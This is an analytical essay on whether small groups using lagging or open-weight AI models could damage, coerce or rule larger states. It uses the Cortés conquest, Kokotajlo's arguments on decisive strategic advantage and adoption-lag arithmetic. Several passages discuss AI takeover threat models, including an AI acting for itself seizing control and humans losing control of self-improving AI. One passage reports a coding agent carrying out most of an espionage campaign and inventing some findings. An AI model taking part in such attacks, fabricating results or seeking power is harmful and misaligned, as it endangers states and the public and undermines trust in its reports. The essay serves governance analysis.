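# Lagging AI systems as a force multiplier for small groups against larger states

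## The question and its terms

One question in AI governance, the study of how societies direct and limit the development and use of AI, is whether a small group could use a second-rate AI system to gain power over a much larger state. The field mostly focuses on the most capable models and the few companies and countries that build them. But developers also publish capable models that anyone can download, and a small group may be able to use one to cause a government serious trouble. It is much less clear when causing such trouble amounts to having power over the state.

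In 2022, criminals attacked the government of Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The government declared a national emergency, as *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts. The attackers did this without today's AI. Twenty people trying it again could use a downloaded model that trails the best ones by some months but can search for weak points day and night, write malicious code and sort stolen files. They might aim to shut down the ministries, to make the government pay or repeal a law, or to govern the country themselves. Their chances probably differ for each goal, and the existence of a better model elsewhere may make little difference to any of them.

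### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. The definition includes unreleased models because the public often cannot use the strongest ones. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A lagging AI system is one clearly less capable than the frontier models of its day. The capability gap is how far it trails them, measured in months of progress or points on a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "system" for a model together with the components around it, so a group can improve its system without changing the model, by giving it better tools.

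An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter. It is the obvious choice for a small group because the developer cannot cut off access. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026), an economic model of open release, contrasts weights with the cheap drones used in the war in Ukraine. Drones need production, operators and maintenance, whereas anyone can copy weights across the world and nobody can easily recall them. But some models are far too large for a home computer, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

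A polity is an organised political community with a government; the word covers the Aztec empire as well as Costa Rica. A force multiplier lets a given number of people achieve what would otherwise take many more. AI fits that description best where skilled labour is scarce, and Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that hacking is such a field, with far more vulnerable organisations than people trained to attack them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators handed an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to a commercial coding agent, which targeted roughly thirty organisations and breached a few. They still had to check its findings by hand, because the model invented some of them. A force multiplier can also only increase a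 capacity the group already has, and software that does the work of a hundred hackers does not give the group more soldiers.

The offence-defence balance is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with preventing the attack. The idea comes from the study of war, where a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) found that writers also use the term for several other things, including the extent of the damage and the power to coerce, and he doubts that a single balance is worth defining. Defining the balance only by cost avoids some of that confusion, but an attack can be cheap and successful without changing who governs.

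### Damage, leverage and rule

This section distinguishes three outcomes. Damage is harm to people, property or institutions. Leverage is the ability to make a stronger party change its conduct, short of defeating or replacing it. Rule is control of the government, so that officials, soldiers and taxpayers obey the group's orders. These outcomes need not happen in sequence. A gang can wreck a ministry's computers and gain nothing from it, a credible threat can win a concession before any damage occurs, and officers who already command the capital's garrison might take over with hardly any damage.

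It is easier to document damage than to show that the AI made a difference. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. Researchers estimate something close to it with uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with the AI than with, say, only the internet. By this standard, a repeat of the Costa Rican emergency would by itself prove little about AI, since criminals caused the first one without it. To show that AI made a difference, the repeat would have to be the work of fewer or less skilled people, or take them much less time.

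Evidence of leverage requires a demand, a change in the state's conduct, and some reason to think that the demand caused the change. If a group does heavy damage to a state but the state doesn't change its conduct, the group has gained no leverage. Lohn notes that the low cost of entry to hacking may let a smaller, less advanced nation threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one, and so gain influence even if the risk of outright attack falls. This is an argument about what could happen.

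Ruling a country demands far more than disrupting it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as being able to get the results one wants, even when other people resist. In their definition of an extreme concentration of power, AI must enable the actor to acquire power, the actor must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They have a global catastrophe in mind, a higher bar than control of one country, but the same sequence applies. A group that paralyses ministries for a week has met the first condition at most. Stead and Hobbs explain that the rest is hard because heads of state have needed the public's labour and cooperation, as well as generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might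 turn on them. AI could some day replace much of that, but twenty people with a downloaded model that is good at hacking have not replaced any of it.

### The defence that is actually in place

A state facing a small group may not have the world's best AI model, and even if it does, it may not have put that model's discoveries to use. Comparing the group's lagging model with the world's best can therefore understate the group's strength relative to the state.

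Frontier models belong to a handful of firms in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how this led businesses and government users in allied countries to lose access without warning in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two returned only on 1 July. For nearly three weeks, a ministry that relied on those models had to use whatever else it had installed, while a group running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept its access.

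A state that has the knowledge must still put a defence in place. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, so a remedy already exists. The adoption lag is the time between a defence becoming available and its being in place in the systems that need it, and here it is long. The two companies have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new American national security systems must use the new algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order moved the federal deadline for finishing the switch from 2035 to 2030. The Department of War's DoW PQC Strategy gives that department's systems until the end of 2031. No group is known to be exploiting these weaknesses, the companies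 are withholding their methods, and American officials see no immediate and widespread threat. Still, the American deadlines are those of a rich state that was warned early and has the developers on its side, so other states may take longer.

Poorer defenders do worse. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", firms that run old software, understaff their security and patch late. In the British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades, sometimes because the system must never stop running or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

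In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that as both sides in a cyber conflict invest more, the advantage shifts from attacker to defender, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and a defender who invests enough can find them all. Murphy and Stone accept this reasoning but object that many defenders never make the investment. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The relevant comparison is therefore between the group's AI system and the weakest defence around something the state cannot do without.

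### A simple illustration

Suppose a new attack capability appears in a restricted frontier model in month 0, and the state learns of it at once. The small group's model trails by g months, so the group gains the capability in month g. The state needs d months to install a defence. If d exceeds g, the group has an opening of d − g months.

If g = 5 and d = 9, the group can attack from month 5 and the defence is in place in month 9, so the opening lasts four months. If d = 3 instead, the group's model is just as far behind, but the defence is in place two months before the group can attack, and there is no opening.

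When the group relies on downloadable models, g is the preparation time, meaning the months between a capability appearing in restricted models and in freely downloadable ones. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use it to build defences, many of which need no AI, such as training critical infrastructure operators and planning for recovery after an attack. She also favours modest efforts to lengthen it, but thinks that trying to stop a capability from spreading permanently would be ineffective and oppressive.

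This arithmetic leaves out several things that would make the polity's position worse. A developer may keep a discovery quiet for a while, and with g = 5 and d = 3, a three-month silence is enough to create a one-month opening. The value of d also varies within a polity, since a central bank may patch in days and a rural water company in years. If a new capability appears every four months, with g = 5 and d = 9, each opening begins as the last one closes, and the polity is never fully protected. But an opening is only a chance to do damage. The group still needs the people, money and nerve to use it, and the arithmetic doesn't cover whether the damage would give the group leverage or rule.

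### Relative and absolute capability

Some harms depend on relative capability. A group that wants to get past a defender who also uses AI must find a flaw before the defender's system finds and closes it, so a larger lag helps the defender. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others, which a group cannot get from an AI that lags.

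Other harms depend on crossing an absolute threshold. A model good enough to help a novice make a known pathogen stays good enough however far the frontier advances. Toner makes the same distinction between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". She worries about fixed-capability targets because the cost of reaching a given level falls steeply once a developer has reached it, and a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

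Toner puts attacks on power grids in the second class, along with biological weapons. Hacking fits that class less well, because a defender who patches raises the threshold. Only a better attacker can beat a grid operator who has installed the latest fixes, so success again depends partly on the attacker's ability relative to the defender's. She partly acknowledges this in a footnote, saying that defenders can, to some extent and in some cases, use frontier models against anything weaker.

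A single lagging system can be above the threshold for one target and below it for another. When the British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended company network once in ten attempts. On 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choosing.

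Whether laggards always cross a given threshold eventually is partly a mathematical question, which *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out. Two developers start with the same effective computing power, C₀. Each year, better chips and methods multiply it by a for the developer on a fixed budget, and by a larger number b for the one that also keeps raising its spending. If P(C) is performance at computing power C, the gap after t years is P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀). Where P has a ceiling, as the success rate on a fixed task does, the gap shrinks to zero. Where P has no ceiling, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, which is very slow (the proof also needs P to be reasonably well behaved). The length of task that a model can complete has no ceiling, and on that measure the developer that keeps raising its spending keeps its lead.

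So a follower will eventually be able to cause a harm that requires only completing a fixed task, but it may never gain an advantage that depends on outdoing an opponent. The wait can be long, though. With a = 3 and b = 9, again invented numbers, the leader reaches nine times C₀ after one year and the follower after two, but reaching 81 times C₀ takes the leader two years and the follower four. Real followers have been faster, often matching expensive models in less than a year.

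Nine cases test different parts of the question. Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico concerns rule, and what a small force needs besides better weapons to achieve it. An argument by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which he later corrected, concerns how long a technological lead stays useful. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 give a measure of g. One operator's breach of nine Mexican government agencies tests how much AI multiplies what a single person can do, and whether a breach yields anything beyond damage. The contest over flaws in the Firefox browser tests whether defenders can install fixes within g. The sect Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted weapons of mass killing, tests the absolute threshold. The case of the Houthis in the Red Sea concerns leverage over much stronger states. An experiment on persuasion compares how well small and large models change people's minds. The last case,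 a theory of AI-enabled coups, concerns whether plotters already inside the state need the best model at all.

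## Cortés in Mexico: a small force against an empire

In 1519 the Aztec Empire dominated central Mexico from Tenochtitlan, a city on a lake island where Mexico City now stands. Subject cities mostly kept their own kings and paid tribute. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast that April with a few hundred Spaniards, and in August 1521 the last Aztec emperor surrendered to him. His conquest is the standard example of a small group of outsiders gaining control of a much larger state, and people who worry about AI have cited it.

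### The campaign

Historian Ross Hassig's *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (2016) puts Cortés's landing force at about 450 men. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600, with sixteen horses and ten cannon. Cortés left a third of his men at the coast and marched inland in August with about 300 Spaniards, 40 or 50 warriors from a coastal city and 200 porters.

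Tlaxcala, an independent state that was losing a long war against the Aztecs, fought Cortés for about three weeks in September. The Tlaxcalans had far more men, but only their front ranks could use their weapons, and Spanish crossbows, guns and small cannon could break their formations. The Spaniards were too few to exploit the gaps. They had lost more than 45 men and were nearly out of food when the two sides made an alliance, which Cortés reported as his own victory. Hassig thinks the alliance was the Tlaxcalans' idea. Armies in central Mexico carried similar weapons and found it hard to break each other's lines, and the Tlaxcalans had just seen that the Spaniards could do it.

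Cortés entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519 without a fight. Hassig notes that the Aztecs had more than enough elite warriors to stop him, so the decision to let him in was at least partly political. Six days later he took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner and, on Hassig's account, governed through him for about eight months. This gave a few hundred men something close to control of an empire they had not beaten in battle, for as long as people kept obeying Moctezuma.

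That ended in mid-1520. The governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had ignored, sent an expedition under Pánfilo de Narváez to bring him back. Cortés took 266 Spaniards to the coast, beat Narváez largely through bribes and treachery, and absorbed his men. Meanwhile, the 80 Spaniards still in the capital massacred unarmed Aztecs at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés re-entered the city with a much larger force but was trapped, and he fled on the night of 30 June. He lost more than 860 Spaniards and all his cannon.

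Tlaxcala took in the survivors. The final assault began in May 1521 with three armies, each of about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 native allies. The attackers also had thirteen sailing ships, built to control the lake. One common estimate puts the defenders at 80,000 warriors. The attackers cut off food and water, and the city fell on 13 August.

Hassig's figures for the three main confrontations show how much the coalition changed:

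| Confrontation | Spaniards | Native allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala, September 1519 | about 300 | 40–50 warriors, 200 porters | Stalemate, then alliance |
| Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | about 1,300 | 2,000 warriors from Tlaxcala | Spaniards driven out |
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, May–August 1521 | about 600 in the land armies | 60,000–75,000 | City falls |

The Spaniards did worst when their own numbers were highest. By the time of the siege they made up no more than one per cent of the besiegers, and Hassig thinks native leaders, not Cortés, probably commanded the large armies in battle. Cortés did have enough authority to hang Xicotencatl, a Tlaxcalan leader, for desertion, though Hassig suspects he was only going home for the planting season.

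### What steel and smallpox contributed

According to Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico*, the Spaniards' advantage of iron and steel weapons over stone, wood and copper ones "partially offset" their enemies' numbers. "Partially" seems right, because in June 1520 well over half of the Spaniards died, even though they had the same weapons and were four times as many as had first marched inland.

Smallpox arrived with Narváez's expedition and reached Tenochtitlan that autumn, after the Spaniards had fled. In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994), Robert McCaa compared Spanish accounts with records in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. He concluded that the epidemic killed between a tenth and a half of the population, perhaps near the middle of that range. Hassig puts the toll at about 40 per cent within a year.

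Smallpox also killed people on Cortés's side, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan ruler who had argued for standing by him after the retreat. But it hit the Aztecs at a worse time. Moctezuma had died during the uprising, and his successor Cuitlahua died of smallpox after ruling for about eighty days. A new Aztec ruler normally raided subject towns to make them acknowledge him. Neither Cuitlahua nor his young successor had time to do this, so Cortés could win the towns over one at a time, often by diplomacy. The epidemic's role fits the view of a military history, quoted by McCaa, that the victory was "more political than military".

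### What Kokotajlo inferred

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares the conquest of Mexico with two others from the same few decades. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo was responding to a view he had heard from others in the field, that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined.

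He inferred that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place and quarrels within its own ranks. The force needs an advantage in technology and in strategic and diplomatic skill, but neither advantage has to be large. He was writing about an AI system acting for itself, which he thought might take over without "god-like" inventions. The same reasoning would also apply to a few people using such a system.

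Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains everything. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it, and left, the warriors would not have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He suggests that they would have lacked the experience of the Spanish and Portuguese, who had spent decades dealing with unfamiliar societies and had learned which promises they could break and when a ruler would let them come close enough to seize him.

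In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described a takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you" and said that each victory brings allies for the next battle. This model is better than the one he was attacking, and it fits the table above. It also changes what the case is evidence for, because most of the force that won in 1521 did not belong to the small group in any ordinary sense.

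### The objections

Matthew Barnett, replying to the essay, argued that Old World diseases destroyed the American empires and that military technology and strategy mattered relatively little. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had killed 90 per cent of the population, the Spaniards would still have faced odds of perhaps a thousand to one. Barnett replied that a society that has lost 90 per cent of its people has also lost its chain of command and may hardly exist any more.

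McCaa's range and Hassig's estimate both indicate that the 90 per cent figure is too high for Mexico in 1520. The timing also supports Kokotajlo, because Cortés had made his alliance and captured the emperor before anyone in central Mexico caught smallpox. But the Aztecs then drove him out, and his lasting victory came after the epidemic. Kokotajlo later wrote down predictions and questions about conquistadors and checked them against a long nineteenth-century history. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance without the disease, and possibly more than 50 per cent. He was open about his uncertainty, but the history was a weak test because, as a reader pointed out, its author lacked many documents that later historians have used.

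Kokotajlo first responded to the critics by adding a caveat to the essay that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading more history. A narrower version still seems worth keeping. Cortés needed a large, organised enemy of the Aztecs more than he needed general chaos, and he found one within weeks of leaving the coast.

Historians make this point about allies more strongly than the forum did. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo cites the historian Matthew Restall, who lists the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire among the myths of the conquest. According to HistoryNet, Restall sees Cortés as a mediocre captain who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples. Cortés said he massacred nobles at the city of Cholula in October 1519 in response to a plot. But according to a review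 on the history site Not Even Past, Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish the city for going over to the Aztecs. Hassig also thinks the Tlaxcalans prompted it, partly to test whether Cortés was loyal to them.

If so, it is fair to ask who was using whom. The Tlaxcalans expected the winner to collect tribute and leave other cities' politics and religion alone, as was usual in central Mexico. Carballo explains that Spain was building an empire of direct control, so the allies had misjudged what they were helping to create. They did keep a degree of self-government through the rest of the century. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels and ended up on top, and he credits this only partly to Spanish cunning.

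Two earlier expeditions from Cuba had reached the Mexican coast, in 1517 and 1518, and conquered nothing. When a listener at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. He argued in defence that the Americas had only two empires of that size and both fell. But a reader of his predictions noted that Europeans had much less success against the Maya, whose politics were more fragmented, and achieved little in Japan or China. Three selected successes can show that such a conquest is possible, which is all that "occasionally" implies. Estimating how likely the next attempt is to work would also require a count of attempts, which nobody in the exchange produced.

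Another reply disputed that the advantage was modest. It quoted a military historian who puts Native American armies thousands of years behind Old World ones in weapons and tactics, mainly because they lacked things the Old World had long had, such as horses, metal axes and disciplined close formations. After his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses above steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and thought the lake ships might have been essential. He added that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. If the historian is right, the conquest is even weaker evidence about groups with a small lead, and weaker still about groups that are behind.

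### Lanchester's laws

How much better would the Spaniards have needed to be to win alone? Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of combat in 1916 that gives a rough answer. Thayer Watkins sets out the derivation. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers on each side, and let c₁ and c₂ be the rates at which one fighter on each side puts enemies out of action. If everyone can fight at once, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

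dn₁/dt = −c₂n₂ and dn₂/dt = −c₁n₁

The sides are evenly matched when they lose the same proportion of their strength per unit of time, so that c₂n₂/n₁ = c₁n₁/n₂. Multiplying through by n₁n₂ gives c₂n₂² = c₁n₁². A force's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units, which is Lanchester's square law.

If 500 fighters face 50,000, they are outnumbered 100 to 1, and each must be 100² = 10,000 times as effective as an opponent for the sides to be equal. The ratio is squared because each of the 500 has 100 opponents to defeat and is attacked by all 100 at once.

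A small force is at less of a disadvantage in hand-to-hand fighting. Soldiers in the rear cannot fight until they reach the enemy, so strength grows only in proportion to numbers, according to *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) on the history blog Airminded. Under this linear law, the sides are equal when c₁n₁ = c₂n₂, where c is the effectiveness of each soldier and n is the number of soldiers, so the 500 need to be 100 times as effective as their opponents. Each must defeat 100 opponents, but they arrive a few at a time.

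The linear law is closer to what happened at Tlaxcala, where only the front ranks could fight, and on the narrow causeways into Tenochtitlan. Even there the Spaniards fell short. At Tlaxcala they were losing men they could not replace, and Hassig thinks slightly more persistence from the Tlaxcalans would have destroyed them. Neither law is a reliable measure, since historians who compared numbers with losses in real battles have found no clear relationship between them. But if 300 well-armed men could not meet the requirement of the linear law, they were far from meeting the harder requirement of the square law.

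Native allies made up for the Spaniards' small numbers. If each Spaniard at the siege was worth ten native warriors, which is a generous assumption, then under the linear law the 600 in the land armies added the equivalent of 6,000 warriors to at least 60,000. This understates their contribution, because a few men who can break an enemy line are worth more when a large army can follow them through the gap, and the Tlaxcalans seem to have valued the Spaniards for this ability.

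The square law also shows why an opponent's divisions matter. With equal weapons, 500 fighters who meet two groups of 250 one after the other beat the first with about 433 left and the second with about 354 left. If the two groups fought together, the result would be a draw. A force that only wants to make a stronger one change its conduct, as the Houthis have done in the Red Sea, does not need to win such a contest.

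### What a group with worse technology could still have

The Spaniards had better weapons, so the conquest of Mexico gives a rough baseline for what a small force needed even with a technological advantage. A group with a lagging AI system would have to manage without some of that advantage.

A small group with a lagging AI system could still exploit divisions on the other side, as Cortés did. Those divisions did not depend on Spanish weapons. The Tlaxcalans had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and Ixtlilxochitl, a claimant to the throne of Texcoco, the empire's second city, joined Cortés before the siege of Tenochtitlan. Cortés gained a secure base in Texcoco after its king fled. A group today would need a province, an army faction or a rival government with a comparable grievance and its own forces. If the state had no such enemies, the group could not repeat Cortés's approach, whatever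 AI model it used.

Surprise would also remain available. Seizing Moctezuma took access and nerve more than weapons, and it worked because the Aztecs had let the Spaniards in. Surprise wears off, though. When the Spaniards attacked the lakeside city of Ixtlapalapan in January 1521, the defenders broke the dikes and flooded the streets. Good timing takes even fewer resources. Until late 1520 Cortés mostly moved outside the December-to-April war season, when Mexican men were busy in the fields, much as a hacker with an ordinary tool can strike before the victim has installed a fix. He could also bluff that a powerful king backed him, even while the troops on their way to Mexico had orders to arrest him.

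The Spaniards were valuable allies because they had crossbows, cannon and horses, which the Tlaxcalans could not make or breed. A small group with an open-weight model could not count on a similar advantage, because other factions could download the model themselves. The group would have to offer something else, such as people who use the model unusually well, stolen documents or a position inside the government. Superior arms also protected the Spaniards before they had allies. Without those arms, they would probably have died at Tlaxcala in September 1519. The group would lack similar protection unless the state had not deployed the better technology it owns.

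The Spaniards also took over an existing government instead of having to build one. Samuel Wilson, in a University of Texas at Austin article (2024), describes how they put Spaniards or allies in key posts and left the Aztec tribute system largely intact, with tribute collectors continuing to work under the new rulers. A small group that brought down a modern government would likewise need that government's tax officials and police to keep working, and no advantage in weapons or software guarantees that they will.

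## How long a lead lasts: Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

The Spaniards kept their lead in weapons throughout the conquest of Mexico because their opponents could not make cannon or breed horses. A lead in AI may be much shorter, since rivals can read published research, hire the leader's staff and sometimes copy its models. The length of the lead matters when a group has a lagging AI system, because defenders have only that long to prepare before the group has similar tools.

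The most extreme lead is a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as technological and other advantages great enough to allow "complete world domination". Kokotajlo points out in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that someone with this advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail. The conditions that would let someone gain such an advantage also determine how far behind a lagging group will be.

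### The 2019 argument

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) granted that AI progress would be gradual, but still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more. He borrowed a slogan from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo was responding to an objection he had often heard, that no single project could get that far ahead because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. On this view, if progress was gradual and many developers took part, rivals would always be close behind and could join forces against the leader.

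Kokotajlo started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning that a single new ship could defeat all the old ones together. He also imagined sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910, and guessed that it would have about a 90 per cent chance of beating the whole world. He concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them all, though none ever got that far ahead. A lead of 3 years should be enough if progress ran 10 times faster, or 0.3 years (about four months) if it ran 100 times faster.

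He described a toy model to show how a project might build up such a lead. Each project makes discoveries and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all the published discoveries plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world together discovers far more.

Leaks are the obvious threat to a lead. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks much more than one company does, and that spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. He also doubted that rivals could easily pool their research against a leader, because AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking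 face to face. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", live off investors or governments, and keep using everyone else's published work.

### The mistake

A few months later Kokotajlo found a flaw in his argument that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead, by the number of ideas a project is ahead and by the time its rival needs to catch up. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a three-year lead requires ten times as many hoarded ideas, so a lead measured in time shrinks unless the hoard grows to match.

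He explained this with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. Now suppose the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90 per cent from public research. It is as if a strong wind provided 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration and pushed the other car equally hard. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

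### A worked example

In an invented example, a leader is three years ahead when everyone gains 10 ideas a year, so it has 30 ideas that the follower lacks. Progress then speeds up to 100 ideas a year. The leader discovers 10 of these in private, and the follower gets only the 90 public ones. After a year the leader is 30 + 10 = 40 ideas ahead. At 90 ideas a year, the follower needs 40/90 = 0.44 years, or about five months, to cover that gap.

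If the leader keeps 50 of the 100 ideas private, it is 30 + 50 = 80 ideas ahead after a year. The follower now gains only 50 ideas a year, so the lead is 80/50 = 1.6 years.

More generally, let the leader start L years ahead at a pace of r ideas a year. The pace then rises to R, and the leader keeps a share h of the new ideas private. After t years:

lead in years = (L × r + h × R × t) / ((1 − h) × R)

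The top of the fraction is the number of ideas the follower lacks, and the bottom is the number it gains each year. With L = 3, r = 10 and R = 100, the formula gives these results:

| Private ideas out of 100 a year | Lead after one year, in ideas | Lead after one year, in time | Time until the lead is three years again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 5 months | 24 years |
| 30 | 60 | 10 months | 6 years |
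| 50 | 80 | 19 months | 2.4 years |

In every row, the leader's lead has grown when measured in ideas and shrunk when measured in time. The last column matters because, by Kokotajlo's conversion, a tenfold speed-up requires a three-year lead. A leader that keeps a tenth of its new ideas private would take a generation to build one.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In this example that would take six years, which is slow. A hundredfold speed-up cuts the lead it needs to 0.3 years and the wait to about seven months, so his guess looks much more plausible at the fast end of Christiano's range.

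The example assumes that the follower discovers nothing by itself, which exaggerates the leader's advantage. On the other hand, it lets the follower use every public idea immediately, without the chips and skilled staff this would require in reality. It also assumes that the speed-up happens overnight, all ideas count equally and nobody steals any. Unlike in Kokotajlo's model, having more ideas doesn't make the leader faster, and this omission could matter a great deal.

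Time may also be the wrong measure of a lead. A reader asked whether world domination would depend instead on being ahead in ideas. Kokotajlo admitted that his model was "a bit janky" on this point, and said he would like to see data on whether the lead a conqueror needs has shortened as discovery has sped up.

Another reader thought the main claim still held despite the flaw, since a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but said his argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because leads shrink more strongly the more widely research is distributed. A third reader suggested that hoarding gets easier if research speeds up and leaking doesn't. Kokotajlo accepted this and predicted that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past.

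### Can anyone lock in a lead?

The example omits feedback that some people expect to dominate. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its proponents think that once AI systems do most AI research, the best systems will improve fastest, so even a small early lead will grow until it is insurmountable.

Anthropic proposes a policy along these lines in *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China. It argues that America and its allies might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to stop Chinese developers from smuggling advanced chips and from using such chips in foreign data centres. They would also have to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic expects the lead to reinforce itself, since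 a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better training methods, and its models then help to build their successors. It cites a forecast that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

In the worked example's terms, distillation turns some of the leader's private ideas into public ones, and a chip shortage limits what the follower can do with any of them, so the proposal targets the right quantities. But Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese rivals, and its own account gives some reason for doubt. Three American administrations have restricted chip sales to China, and Anthropic estimates the current lead at "at least several months". It may be right to blame loopholes, but a lead that depends on closing all of them is hard to call locked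 in.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring domination. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. They dispute the idea that a particular level of capability gives its owner power over everyone one step behind. On a numbered scale, an owner at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, even if an owner at level 16 could not. They add that military strength depends largely on having many weapons, and robots may not speed up manufacturing soon enough to turn a short software lead into armies.

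They also think a long lead is hard to keep. They say people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level could hold off the best-resourced states. A state could therefore steal a model's weights and catch up, if it had the skill to run and improve the model. A state that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres. They admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI might help developers secure their systems.

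One objection is that self-improving AI could open a huge gap before anyone reacts. They reply that such speed makes humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no government or company holds the advantage. This is a good reason not to want such a race, but a weaker reason to expect short leads, because a developer could gain a long lead over its rivals and then lose control of its AI.

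The argument about theft also applies less to a small group than to a state. Twenty people could not mount the kind of operation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. They need someone else to publish a capable model, and Anthropic says that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from releasing their best models openly. Moonshot AI nonetheless released Kimi K3 for download two months after that essay. If developers did stop publishing, a group that relies on downloads could fall further behind even if the gap between America and China stayed the same.

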